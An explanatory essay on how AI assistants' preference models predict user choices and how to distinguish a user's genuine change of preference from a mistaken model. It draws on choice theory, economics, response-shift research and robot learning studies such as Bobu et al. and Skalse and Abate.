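# Telling a Changed Person from a Mistaken Model of That Person

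## How an assistant predicts a person, and what a run of failed predictions can mean

Software assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude adapt to the people who use them. An assistant keeps some record of what a person has chosen, rated, corrected or asked for, and uses it to predict what the person will want next, such as a short answer or a long one. The rule that turns the record into a prediction is the assistant's preference model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) defines a preference model as a function that takes a situation and two options and returns the probability that the first option is preferred to the second in that situation.

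When a preference model that used to predict a person's choices well begins to fail, the person may have changed. The model may also have been wrong about them from the start, in a way that did not show until now, or the failures may just reflect the ordinary variation in people's choices. The failures can look much the same in all three cases, but the sensible responses are quite different.

### Where the evidence comes from

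Some evidence about a person is explicit, such as a typed request to "keep it brief" or a choice on a settings page. The rest is implicit, and the assistant has to infer it from behaviour. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) divides preferences into these two kinds, and commercial assistants use both. When ChatGPT's memory feature launched in April 2024, it mostly saved things when given a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a newer system in June 2026, describes a background process that reviews past chats and writes a summary of the user, partly because the older saved memories tended to become outdated. Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation, including notes on communication preferences, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* the user can open,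 edit or delete each note. A note that reads "prefers short answers" is a rough preference model, because it changes what the assistant writes next time.

Research systems more often work with numbers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) describes how each kind of feedback becomes training data. A rating scores one response, say 7 out of 10, and training moves the model's predicted score towards it. A comparison is a choice between two responses, and training raises the predicted probability of that choice. A correction is an improved version of something the system did, which Metz and colleagues treat as a comparison that the improved version wins. People can also describe what they like in general terms ("tables are good"), which attaches a value to a feature rather than to a single response.

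Earlier, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) had brought most of these under one formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, and newer work such as *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses it. They treat a person's behaviour towards a machine as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has laid the options out. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the act counts as choosing that the robot stand still over what it was about to do. The designer has to specify which options the person was choosing among and what each would have meant for the machine's behaviour. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer who gets the implicit options wrong may draw worse conclusions about what the person wants.

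All of this evidence is imperfect. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that users may not list all their preferences in a prompt and may not even be aware of them, which is a reason to learn from the edits they make to a draft. But edits can also mislead, and *Actionable Feedback* (2026), on clinicians who edit machine-written documentation, cautions against treating every edit as a model of what the machine should have written. A doctor who adds a line to a note may be recording a fact the software never had, rather than showing how she likes her notes.

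### The choice rule

Most of these systems get from scores to choices in the same way. The model gives each option a score, r, which is higher for options the person likes more, and the Bradley-Terry rule turns two scores into a probability:

P(a over b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b))))

Zermelo introduced the rule in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces its spread from sports rankings and psychometrics to the reward models that developers use to tune language models on human comparisons.

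Suppose a short answer scores 2.2 for some person and a long one scores 0. Then exp(-2.2) is about 0.11, and 1/1.11 is about 0.9, so the rule gives the short answer a probability of about 0.9. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 0 gives 0.5. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 7.2 and 5 would also give 0.9.

The prediction is uncertain because the rule includes noise. In one derivation that Fang and colleagues describe, a random amount is added to each option's score at the moment of choice, and the person chooses the option with the higher total. The random amount represents whatever affects the choice but is not captured by the scores, such as a moment of distraction or a toss-up between two answers that are about equally good. It also includes any systematic influence that the modeller left out. If a person wants long answers on Mondays and the model has no input for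 the day of the week, that preference appears as noise.

The amount of noise matters as much as the gap. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the rule with the gap divided by an explicit noise scale. Doubling the noise makes a gap of 2.2 act like a gap of 1.1, so the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.75, although the person likes short answers exactly as much as before. Choices between two options reveal only the ratio of the gap to the noise, so a weaker preference and a more erratic chooser can produce the same record. The formula of Jeon and colleagues uses the inverse of the noise scale, as a coefficient β for how rational the person is.

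In its plain form, the rule also doesn't allow for change. Fang and colleagues describe its scores as static, though extensions let them vary with time or with facts about the situation. If someone switched from short answers to long ones, a plain model trained on the whole record would learn a compromise that fits neither period. The whole approach assumes that people pick what they like best, apart from random slips. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, expect assumptions of this kind to be wrong in most real situations. In their mathematical analysis, the version that allows for slips tolerates at least moderate departures from how people actually choose, and is more robust than the version in which people never slip.

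### Mara

Mara is an invented user who has long asked an assistant about recipes, opening hours and the meanings of words. When she could choose between a short answer and a long one, she nearly always chose the short one, so the assistant's preference model now predicts "short" with probability 0.9. Lately, though, when the assistant replies with three lines, she keeps asking for the full version.

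If a model gives a 0.9 probability that a person will ask for a short answer, one request in ten should still be for a long one, so a single long request is no surprise. Three in a row are much less likely. If the 0.9 were right and the requests independent, any given three would all be for long answers one time in a thousand. A run like that probably needs an explanation, and there are at least seven candidates.

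- The long requests are noise. Neither Mara nor her situation is any different, and her choices will settle back to nine short in ten.
- Her preference has changed. Given a question she asked last year, with the same two answers in front of her, she would now take the long one.
- Her circumstances have changed. She has started a new job and brings different questions, but on last year's questions she would still take last year's short answers.
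- The assistant had too little data. If the 0.9 rests on ten choices, nine of them short, her true rate could easily be 0.7, and then a few long requests close together are nothing odd.
- The model lacks a context feature, a fact about the situation on which her choice depends. Mara has always wanted long answers about work and short ones about everything else, and the model has no input for what a question is about.
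- The assistant misread her. She wrote that the report she was drafting ought to be longer, and the software filed this as a wish for longer replies.
- The assistant caused the change. Its short answers had become so clipped that she learned to ask for more, or a spell of good long answers gave her a taste for them.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The new job and the missing feature would very likely both contribute to the failures. The person asks work questions because of the job, and the model predicts them badly because it never had an input for topic. With that input, it would have predicted the long requests correctly whether or not the person had a new job.

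Several of the candidates appear in data on real people. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 participants in PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated the answers of 21 language models to their own prompts. Longer answers earned higher ratings on average, but participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight, so a request like Mara's carries information about later choices. Length also counted for more when the prompt was long or the conversation was about a controversial topic, and a model that ignored such things would make errors like those Mara's assistant is making.

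The same study shows how little a few conversations reveal about one person. Participants as a group differed stably in how much they cared about length. But with a median of six conversations each, feature weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations hardly correlated with those from the other half (0.021 on average across the features). Requests can also be misread. Chen and colleagues used fixed text rules to detect requests for longer answers, and when an independent coder read 40 of the flagged conversations, only three quarters contained such a request. A current language model may well read better than those rules, but it is still easy to mistake what "longer" refers to.

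*DRACULA* (2026), a study of which steps people want a research agent to take, includes a case of changed circumstances. Eighteen participants returned to queries they had answered before and chose again. One had first wanted the report to open with definitions of fall detection to suit the audience, but later dropped the definitions, saying they "already know what a fall is". The first version was for sharing, and the second was for the participant's own reading. The study calls this a changed preference, but under a stricter definition that holds the situation fixed, the change was in the report's purpose.

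Noise is the easiest explanation to get wrong, and the mistake can go either way. Formenti and colleagues exclude near-ties when they look for errors in preference models, because a reversal between two options that a person likes about equally may be noise rather than a sign of bad learning. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which traces how interests evolve in a million real engagement events, describes the opposite risk, that a system will dismiss a new interest as noise while the signal is still small. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) includes the assistant as a possible cause of change in its definition of the problem, where preferences "may change as the user interacts with the assistant".

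### Why the diagnosis matters

If Mara's preference really has changed, the assistant should give her old choices little or no weight, because they describe how she used to choose. Engineers call this forgetting. Without it, a simple tally of a hundred old choices, ninety of them for short answers, would keep favouring "short" until she had asked for a long answer more than eighty times in a row.

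Suppose instead that she has always wanted long answers about work. All her old choices are still good evidence, because nearly all of them concern recipes and opening hours, and she still wants short answers about those. An assistant that discarded the record would send her long answers about boiling an egg, and would have to relearn from new errors that she wants short ones. It would be better to refit, which means keeping the old evidence and explaining it with a better model, in this case one that takes topic as an input. Fitted to the same record, that model predicts that she wants short answers about eggs and long answers about contracts.

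The other explanations call for different responses. The assistant should leave its model as it is if the long requests are noise, and discard the newest entries if it misread her.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, measured how much worse a model does when it keeps too much old evidence about a user or forgets too much. In one of their examples, which could describe Mara, a user who switches from wanting concise answers to wanting detailed ones still cares about factual accuracy. They took PRISM's ratings, introduced shifts into some users' preferences, and compared methods for choosing which language model's response to show. With a moderate amount of change, models that never updated scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 for choosing at random. Methods that down-weighted or dropped all old evidence equally did better but scored 3 to 10 points below PEARL, which raises the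 model's uncertainty only along the features where a prediction has just gone surprisingly wrong. When preferences did not change, PEARL did about as well as showing the response with the highest predicted score.

PEARL responds to the size of a prediction error, regardless of its cause. Its mechanism activates when an error exceeds that user's running average, which happened in about 40% of interactions, and a misread request could trigger it as readily as a change of taste. The result with stable preferences is somewhat reassuring about noise. However, the researchers introduced the changes in the experiment themselves, and if a model makes errors because it has no input for topic, increasing its uncertainty about length will not fix them.

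The diagnosis also affects what the assistant should do next. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, consider a home assistant that is unsure which of several actions its user would like. If long observation shows that the user's preferences simply vary, the assistant may as well take a likely action that is easy to undo, since more questions would only be a nuisance. If it has seen too little of this person in this situation, a question is worth the interruption. The paper is a position paper and reports no experiment, but its reasoning applies fairly well to Mara. The assistant would learn a great deal from asking her "is this for work?" if it has failed to account for topic, but almost nothing if she is merely inconsistent.

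## What counts as a changed preference

Mara's preference has changed if she would now choose differently between the same two answers to the same question, having learned nothing new about either. Otherwise it hasn't changed, even if she has requested many long answers lately. Let P_t(a over b | s, i) be the probability that she picks a over b at time t, in situation s and with information i. Her preference has changed if this probability differs between two times while a, b, s and i stay the same.

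If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7, Mara's preference may have weakened or her choices may have become more erratic. But noise alone cannot take the probability below 0.5, so a fall to 0.2 means that she now prefers the other answer.

It is hard to decide what to include in the situation, s. If s includes everything, even the date, no situation recurs and so no preference can change. But every bad mood counts as a change of preference if s includes too little. A workable rule is to include whatever can come and go while the person otherwise stays the same, such as the day of the week, hunger, hurry, mood and the wording of the question. The rule doesn't settle every case, since a low mood that lasts all winter could count as part of the situation or as a change in the person.

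*Preferences* (2006), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, treats some bodily changes as closely connected with changes in preference itself. For example, eating varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones. For prediction, however, it is more convenient to count hunger as part of the situation, because it returns every day and what an assistant learned about a hungry person last month will be useful the next time that person is hungry.

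Changes in prices or available options can also change what someone chooses without changing what they prefer. If long answers start to use up a monthly allowance, Mara may switch to short ones without liking them any better. If the assistant begins to offer tables, she may take a table every time and still rank the short and long answers as she always did. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues allow preferences to change when unforeseen possibilities come to light, and in a sense Mara has gained a preference, because she had no view about tables before. But one would have to offer her just the short and long answers again to find out whether her old preference survives.

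### Stigler and Becker's fixed tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that nearly all of what people call changing taste is really a change in circumstances. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they argued, an economist should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes and never accept "tastes changed" as the explanation.

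To make this work, Stigler and Becker used a broad idea of price. In their theory, people want goods only because they can combine them with time, skill and knowledge to produce "commodities", the things they want for their own sake. Music appreciation is one such commodity. It isn't sold, but it has a "shadow price", the cost of producing a little more of it. Listening builds skill, or "consumption capital", which makes later listening more productive. Suppose a novice needs two hours to get the enjoyment that a practised listener gets in one, and each values an hour at $20. Ignoring the value of practice for future listening, a unit of appreciation costs the novice $40 and the practised listener $20. The practised listener consumes more of it, as people do when something gets cheaper, and an observer concludes that she has acquired a taste for music.

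Each use of heroin, by contrast, reduces the capital from which a user produces euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin. If users give up only a little euphoria as a result, they will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. Stigler and Becker explain advertising by what it leads people to believe about a product, and fashion by a steady desire for social distinction, which last year's styles no longer provide.

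They concede that nobody can prove the thesis directly and want readers to judge it by its usefulness, which is its strongest point. "Her tastes changed" can explain any behaviour after the fact and so rules nothing out, whereas an explanation based on prices has testable consequences. Theirs implies, for example, that a tax on a harmfully addictive good will reduce addicts' use only a little, and that a tax on a beneficially addictive one will reduce use a lot. It also implies that older people will adapt less to a permanent change in their surroundings, because they have fewer years to benefit from learning new ways. Similarly, a software assistant that attributes every failed prediction to a change in the user will never detect that its model lacked an input.

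There are good reasons to resist the full thesis, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that social imitation, parental influence and habit formation have all been used to explain behavior successfully in terms of changing preferences. It also argues that self-restraint is hard to understand if preferences are fixed, since a person who plans to curb an appetite assumes that it can change. Most people also remember losing interest in their childhood games, and it would be strange to say that only their beliefs about the games changed. But it would be odd to rely heavily on memory alone, since growing skill and growing taste may feel alike from the inside.

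Nobody observes euphoria, style or music capital directly, so a theorist can adjust them to fit the behaviour about as freely as others adjust tastes. The assumptions that keep tastes fixed may therefore be just as ad hoc as assuming that tastes changed. Economists have had this argument over the demand for meat, where explanations with fixed tastes and explanations with changing tastes can fit the same purchases.

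The dispute matters less for an assistant than it might seem, because the assistant has to predict which answer a person will pick. Suppose a year of practice has made Mara quick at skimming. Stigler and Becker would say that long answers now take her less effort and that her taste for understanding things hasn't changed. By the definition above, her preference between the two answers has changed, because with the same answers and the same information she now picks the other one. Both descriptions can be true, since a taste for understanding and a preference between two answers are different things.

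### Basic and derived preferences

Philosophers distinguish preferences that rest on beliefs from those that do not. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone prefers fluoride toothpaste only because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. Her preference for the toothpaste is derived from her more basic preference for healthy teeth.

A derived preference can reverse while the basic ones stay the same. Suppose avoiding cavities is worth 10 to her and the nicer flavour of a plain toothpaste is worth 1. She thinks her chance of avoiding cavities is 0.9 with fluoride and 0.7 without. The fluoride toothpaste is then worth 9 to her and the plain one 7 + 1 = 8, so she buys fluoride. If she comes to believe that fluoride does nothing, the value of the fluoride toothpaste drops to 7 and she buys the plain one, though she values teeth and flavour exactly as before. By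 the strict definition, this is a change of information, whether or not the new belief is true, and she would go back to fluoride if someone convinced her that it works after all.

A person may instead grow tired of mustard A and come to prefer mustard C without any new belief about either. The encyclopedia calls this a valuational change and points out that it may not be enough to predict her full new ranking. If she used to rank mustard B between the two, her new order could be C, A, B or C, B, A. Similarly, if Mara now prefers long answers to short ones, an assistant can't infer from that alone how she ranks medium ones.

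Formal models differ in which of these changes they allow. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, describes three models. In the most restrictive, only a person's information can change. In the second, her prior beliefs can also change, and in the most general, her fundamental desires can change too. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A model of non-informational preference change*, object that the standard model treats learning as the only source of change and so does not account for changes that come from experience or psychological shifts.

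Models of this sort also describe how the rest of a person's ranking should adjust when one part changes. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) compares Bradley's approach with one by Hansson and criticises Bradley's as unrealistic, among other faults. He notes that readers often take both as advice on how a rational agent should revise her preferences. But an assistant needs to know how people actually revise them, and someone who stops liking one mustard may not adjust how they rank the others.

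### Preferences made at the moment of choice

So far Mara has had a ranking of answers, which her choices reveal. Much psychological research suggests that people often have no such ranking ready. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences while answering a question about them. The main evidence is that equivalent ways of asking get different answers. In the classic demonstration, people consider one bet that will probably win a small sum and another that will probably win nothing but could win a large one. Many choose the safer bet when asked to pick one, yet put a higher price on the riskier bet when asked what each is worth. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describe people building preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones.

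Such preferences can be short-lived. Simon (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but had returned to baseline a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. Simon interprets this to mean that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not bound by them in later decisions. An assistant that asked Mara what she values just after she had made a difficult choice might therefore record a preference that would be gone within minutes.

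Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist at all if different procedures produce different orderings. For prediction, a modest answer is that Mara may build her preference afresh each time, but in much the same way when the question and circumstances are the same. A preference change is then a lasting shift in how she answers the same question. The method of asking has to be part of s, along with mood and hunger, because otherwise Mara will seem like a different user when an assistant switches from star ratings to side-by-side choices. On some matters, she may have no stable pattern to change. If her choice between two layouts flips with the order in which she sees them, it makes little sense to ask whether her taste in layouts has changed since spring.

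People may also need to find out what they like. *Preference Discovery* cites evidence that they systematically mispredict their own happiness and fail to predict changes in their tastes. Mara might have avoided long answers for years, then read one by accident and found that she enjoys them. If she would have enjoyed them just as much last year, then by the strict definition only her information has changed. If reading one made her like them, her preference has changed. Her choices would look the same either way, and I doubt that she could reliably say which had happened.

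### Response shift

A person's ratings can also change because they use the scale differently. Quality-of-life researchers, who ask patients to rate their own health over months or years, call this kind of problem response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard's explanation was that they had become stricter about what counts as dogmatic.

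Later work distinguished three processes. In recalibration, the person's internal standard changes. Someone who rates back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after having a kidney stone. In reprioritisation, the person changes how much weight they give to each part of what they are rating, as when someone with lasting injuries from a car crash comes to care more about relationships than about physical abilities. In reconceptualisation, the person changes what they think it includes. Someone who thought of exhaustion as physical may, after a period of depression, count it as part of mental health.

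A simple formula shows how each would affect an assistant's data. Suppose a person's rating of an answer is f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...), where each x is how well the answer does on some feature, such as accuracy or brevity, each w is how much the person cares about that feature, and f converts the total into a number of stars. Recalibration changes f. As long as better answers still get higher numbers, the person would choose the same answers as before, so their preferences haven't changed. Reprioritisation changes the weights and can reverse choices, so it is often a preference change. Reconceptualisation changes which features the person includes in the word on the scale. Someone who starts to include tone in "helpful" will rate answers differently, but may have cared about tone all along when choosing between them.

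*Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, found that reconceptualisation and reprioritisation commonly occurred together. Vanier and colleagues define response shift as an effect that occurs whenever the change in scores is not fully explained by change in what the scores are meant to measure. They treat the three processes as ways this can happen, and no longer as part of the definition.

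The effects seem to be common but mostly small. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, and 130 of them detected some response shift. But the studies tested for 4,868 effects and found only 793. Median recalibration effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and those for the other two processes rarely exceeded 0.15. The studies were about health, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people rate software.

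One common check is the "then-test", in which people re-rate their earlier state by their present standards. A patient in *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* scored his pain at 8 before treatment and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thought the first score should have been 6, which cuts his improvement from three points to one. But the method relies on memory, and people may infer how they used to feel from how much they think they must have changed. An assistant has an advantage because it can show a person the same answer they rated last year.

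### Four hard cases

A woman who loves nuts learns that she is allergic to them and stops eating them. Her beliefs about what nuts will do to her have changed, but she may like the taste as much as ever. If a doctor then told her that the diagnosis was a mistake and she went straight back to eating them, her basic preference would not have changed. After ten years of avoiding nuts, though, the smell might disgust her, and she might refuse them even after learning they were safe for her. In that case, the diagnosis would have changed her beliefs first and eventually her preference.

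A person who wants long answers only on Sundays has a single, stable preference that depends on the day. The Alignment Forum post *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the similar example of someone who likes apples during the week and oranges at weekends. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) indexes each preference by user, context, attribute and time. Sunday and Monday are different contexts. If the person wanted short answers on Sundays until March and has wanted long ones since, the context is the same but the time differs, so the preference has changed. In the paper's benchmark, 18 of 56 combinations of user and attribute have different settings for work and personal life, but the four users are simulated and based on television characters, so this is not an estimate of how often real people's preferences depend on context.

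In the post's other, harder example, someone may want oranges only after a week of eating apples has made them bored with apples. What they ate recently is temporary, so it belongs in the situation. An assistant without a record of recent meals would see the person's taste as repeatedly changing.

A rater who used to score two answers 8 and 6 now scores them 6 and 4. If she still chooses the first over the second, she has probably become stricter in her scoring. An assistant that took her scores at face value would conclude that she now likes the first answer only as much as she used to like the second. But she would also give these scores if she had come to like all the assistant's answers less, and asking her to compare those answers with each other would not show which change had happened. Adding an option from outside the set, such as writing the answer herself, would help. If she used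 to prefer the assistant's version and now prefers her own, something besides her use of the scale has changed.

A new parent who once read long articles in the evening now asks for everything in two sentences. Stigler and Becker would attribute this to having less time, which a free weekend could test. If the grandparents take the baby and the parent goes back to long articles, the preference for them hasn't changed. If the parent still finds them tedious, it probably has, though tiredness might take more than a weekend to wear off. Choices that involve the child are harder to test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses sudden and radical changes of preference in adult life, which the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative. Last year the parent chose between a quiet flat and one near a school as a person without a child, and nobody can put them back in that position to see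 what they would choose now.

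## What counts as a mistaken model of a person

A preference model is mistaken if it was already wrong about someone before its predictions began to fail, meaning that the probability it gave for some choice differed from the person's true probability at the time. The mistake can go unnoticed for months if the person rarely faces the choices it affects. It can come from too little data, a missing context feature, a wrong account of how choices express preferences, or a misheard request.

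### Four kinds of error

An estimate of 0.9 from only ten of Mara's choices could easily be off, since a true rate of 0.7 would produce nine or more short choices in ten about 15% of the time. At that same rate, the chance of ninety or more in a hundred is below one in a hundred thousand. This mistake is estimation error, and more data of the same kind removes it.

More data helps less if it all comes from the same few situations. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from people, describes how a model learned from demonstrations in only some situations can fit those demonstrations and still be wrong about what the person wanted. A thousand recipe questions would likewise show the assistant how Mara likes her answers about recipes, but it would still have to guess how she likes answers about contracts.

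A model without an input for topic is misspecified, because it can stay wrong however much data it gets. For example, Mara might ask nine in ten of her questions about the household, where she wants a short answer 98% of the time, and one in ten about work, where she wants one only 10% of the time. Her overall rate is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.89, and with enough data the model's prediction will settle at that rate. It will then do well on average but be badly wrong about her work questions. If a new job raises the share of work questions to half, her overall rate falls to 0.54, even though her preferences within each topic haven't changed.

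A missing feature can also lead a system to learn something false. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it does have one for distance from the table, and her push happens to bring the arm nearer the table. The robot infers that she wants the arm lower.

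Even with the right features and plenty of data, a model can misinterpret a choice. Mara may pick the short answer because it appears first on the screen, and the model would attribute her choice to the answer's length. Or she may pick it out of impatience, knowing that tomorrow she would be glad to have the long one. A model that assumes she gives tomorrow's benefits full weight would infer that she gets little from long answers.

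A misheard request, such as Mara's remark about the length of her report, creates a false record. One false entry in a hundred barely changes a tally, but an assistant that keeps written notes may act on a single false note. If the software misreads her the same way every time, more data makes its model of her worse.

### Estimating whether any hypothesis fits

If a model leaves out what a person cares about, her behaviour will often look like noise under every setting of the model. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) extended their 2018 work on robot arms into a general way of measuring this mismatch. An ordinary Bayesian learner compares hypotheses about what someone wants and always ranks one as the most probable, even when all of them are wrong. Bobu and colleagues add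 an estimate of how well any of the hypotheses fits. For demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole movement, the method works as follows.

1. The designer lists features of a movement. In the experiments there were three: the arm's speed, the cup's distance from the table, and how close it came to a laptop.
2. Each hypothesis, θ, gives every feature a weight. The cost of a movement under θ is the weighted sum of its features, and the person prefers movements with lower costs.
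3. The probability of a movement, given θ and a number β, is proportional to exp(-β × cost). At β = 0 the person moves at random. The larger β is, the more reliably she picks the cheapest movement.
4. The robot starts with equal belief in every combination of 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. After each demonstration, Bayes' rule shifts belief towards the combinations that gave it a high probability.
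5. If the most probable β is below some threshold under every θ, the right preference is probably not among the hypotheses. The robot can then stop and ask, or disregard the demonstration.

A bad fit lowers the estimate of β. Suppose a person can move a cup along any of four paths, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 3 under some θ. If she takes the cheapest, the probability of that choice is 0.25 with β = 0, 0.64 with β = 1 and 0.95 with β = 3, so the evidence favours a high β. If she takes the most expensive, the probabilities are 0.25, 0.03 and 0.0001, so the evidence favours a β of about zero. If her choice fits every θ this badly, the estimate of β is low for every θ. At β = 0 all the hypotheses make the same prediction, so the demonstration doesn't change the robot's beliefs about θ, and the robot avoids learning something false.

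An observer can infer only the ratio of preference strength to noise from behaviour, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable between hypotheses. Previously, designers had usually chosen a value of β in advance and kept it constant.

For corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it is moving, the full calculation is too slow. The robot instead works out how the push changed the features and finds the smallest push, u\*, that would have changed them equally. With u for the actual push, k for its number of dimensions and λ for how much people mind the effort, the estimate is

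β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² - ‖u\*‖²))

Someone who wants the cup lower will push it more or less straight down, so u is close to u\* and β is high. If she pushes mostly sideways and the cup drops a little, a much smaller push would have lowered it as far, so β is low and she probably wanted something else. The robot then changes its weights in proportion to how likely it is to have a feature for what she was correcting.

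### The robot-arm experiments

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. When people were told to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right hypothesis. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 combined, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration, but the robot still picked the right weights. When people were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its belief spread over all the hypotheses at the lowest values of β, as the method predicts.

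The method did less well in two other cases. From a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. The method missed the misspecification because a feature it had was correlated with the one it lacked. In the other case, people had to keep the cup close to the table. By the robot's formula, the best movement drops the cup to table height at once and then slides it along, but most people lowered it gradually. The robot had the right feature, but a single demonstration did not clearly identify the right weights, although all 12 together did.

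Another 12 people each made single corrections to a moving arm. The researchers then recalculated β for the same pushes while varying which features the robot had, so one push could correct a known feature in one calculation and a missing feature in another. Values of β were significantly higher when the robot had the feature being corrected (p = 0.0017) and close to zero when it didn't.

In the user study, which appears in both papers, 12 participants corrected a robot that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. They tried each task with a robot that estimated β and with one that learned from every push as if it had the relevant feature. When the robot lacked that feature, estimating β brought the final movement significantly closer to the target (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991), so estimating β does not seem to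 have made learning worse. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but rated the two robots about equally on understanding the task.

The studies were small, and nearly all the user-study participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers also showed participants the movement to teach the robot. This let the researchers score the robot against a known answer, but it also meant that nobody's preference could change during the experiment.

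### What low and high confidence leave open

Bobu and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that a robot may explain a person's behaviour fairly well even when its hypotheses don't include the right preference. This becomes more likely as the number of hypotheses grows. An assistant with thousands of possible features could probably find one, such as the hour or whether Mara typed a question mark, that happens to separate her long requests from her short ones. It would then have a high β and the wrong explanation. Bobu and colleagues propose collecting a larger and more varied set of observations, since one wrong hypothesis is less likely to fit them all.

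A low β is also ambiguous, because the method cannot tell whether the model is missing a preference or has the wrong choice rule. The people who gradually lowered the cup had a preference that the robot had a feature for, but they did not act on it as the formula predicted. If Mara's β were low, the assistant might lack an input for topic, or she might be choosing by position on the screen.

### How far a wrong choice rule can mislead

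Skalse and Abate study what happens when software assumes the wrong rule for how a person acts on their true preferences. Their setup has unlimited data, which rules out estimation error. The software looks for preferences that would produce the person's behaviour under the rule it assumes.

The software can tolerate the most error in its model when it has to get only the person's favourite actions right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if it assumes the standard rule with slips, it will identify the best action in every situation as long as the person takes that action most often and each of the others sometimes, even if the frequencies don't match the rule. But if the software must also correctly rank every possible way of behaving, it can safely be wrong only about β. Someone twice as erratic as the software assumes will appear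 to have preferences half as strong, in the same order. This covers one β for the whole person, so it doesn't help if Mara chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home. Software that assumes people never slip has no guarantee against any error in the rule.

In that analysis, inferred preferences were either equivalent to the true ones or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 if two sets of preferences rank all ways of behaving identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The paper proves that under the standard rule, almost identical behaviour can come from almost opposite preferences, so a slightly wrong rule can lead to very wrong inferred preferences.

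Very weak preferences are the simplest case. If a short answer scores 0.02 more than a long one, the choice rule gives it a probability of 0.505. If it scores 0.02 less, the probability is 0.495. An error of one percentage point in the rule is enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate do not find this example very worrying in itself, because preferences that weak are unlikely. But they show that requiring scores to have a minimum size would not solve the problem. Scores can include large amounts that cancel out in every comparison, so the part that affects choices can still be tiny.

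Skalse and Abate also examine errors about how much people discount the future. In a version of their example with numbers, a person can go straight to a goal, for a reward of 0.5, or make a stop on the way. Under one set of preferences, the stop brings 0 now and 0 at the next step. Under another, it brings 90 now and -100 at the next step. If she values the next step at 0.90 of the present, the stop is worth 0 under both sets (90 - 90 in the second), so she goes straight to the goal either way. At 0.89, the stop is worth 90 - 89 = 1 under the second set, so she would make it. Software that is wrong about her discount rate by 0.01 may therefore infer preferences that rank her two routes in the wrong order. They prove that any error in the rate, however small, can leave the inferred preferences about as far from the truth as unrelated ones. The same holds for errors about what the person's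 actions lead to.

These results are worst cases, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. A single odd pair of preferences, such as one that trades 90 now for -100 later, is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate note that software restricted to simple or likely preferences might do better. The result on discounting applies only when actions affect which situation comes next, so it doesn't apply to Mara's choice between two answers if her next question will be the same either way.

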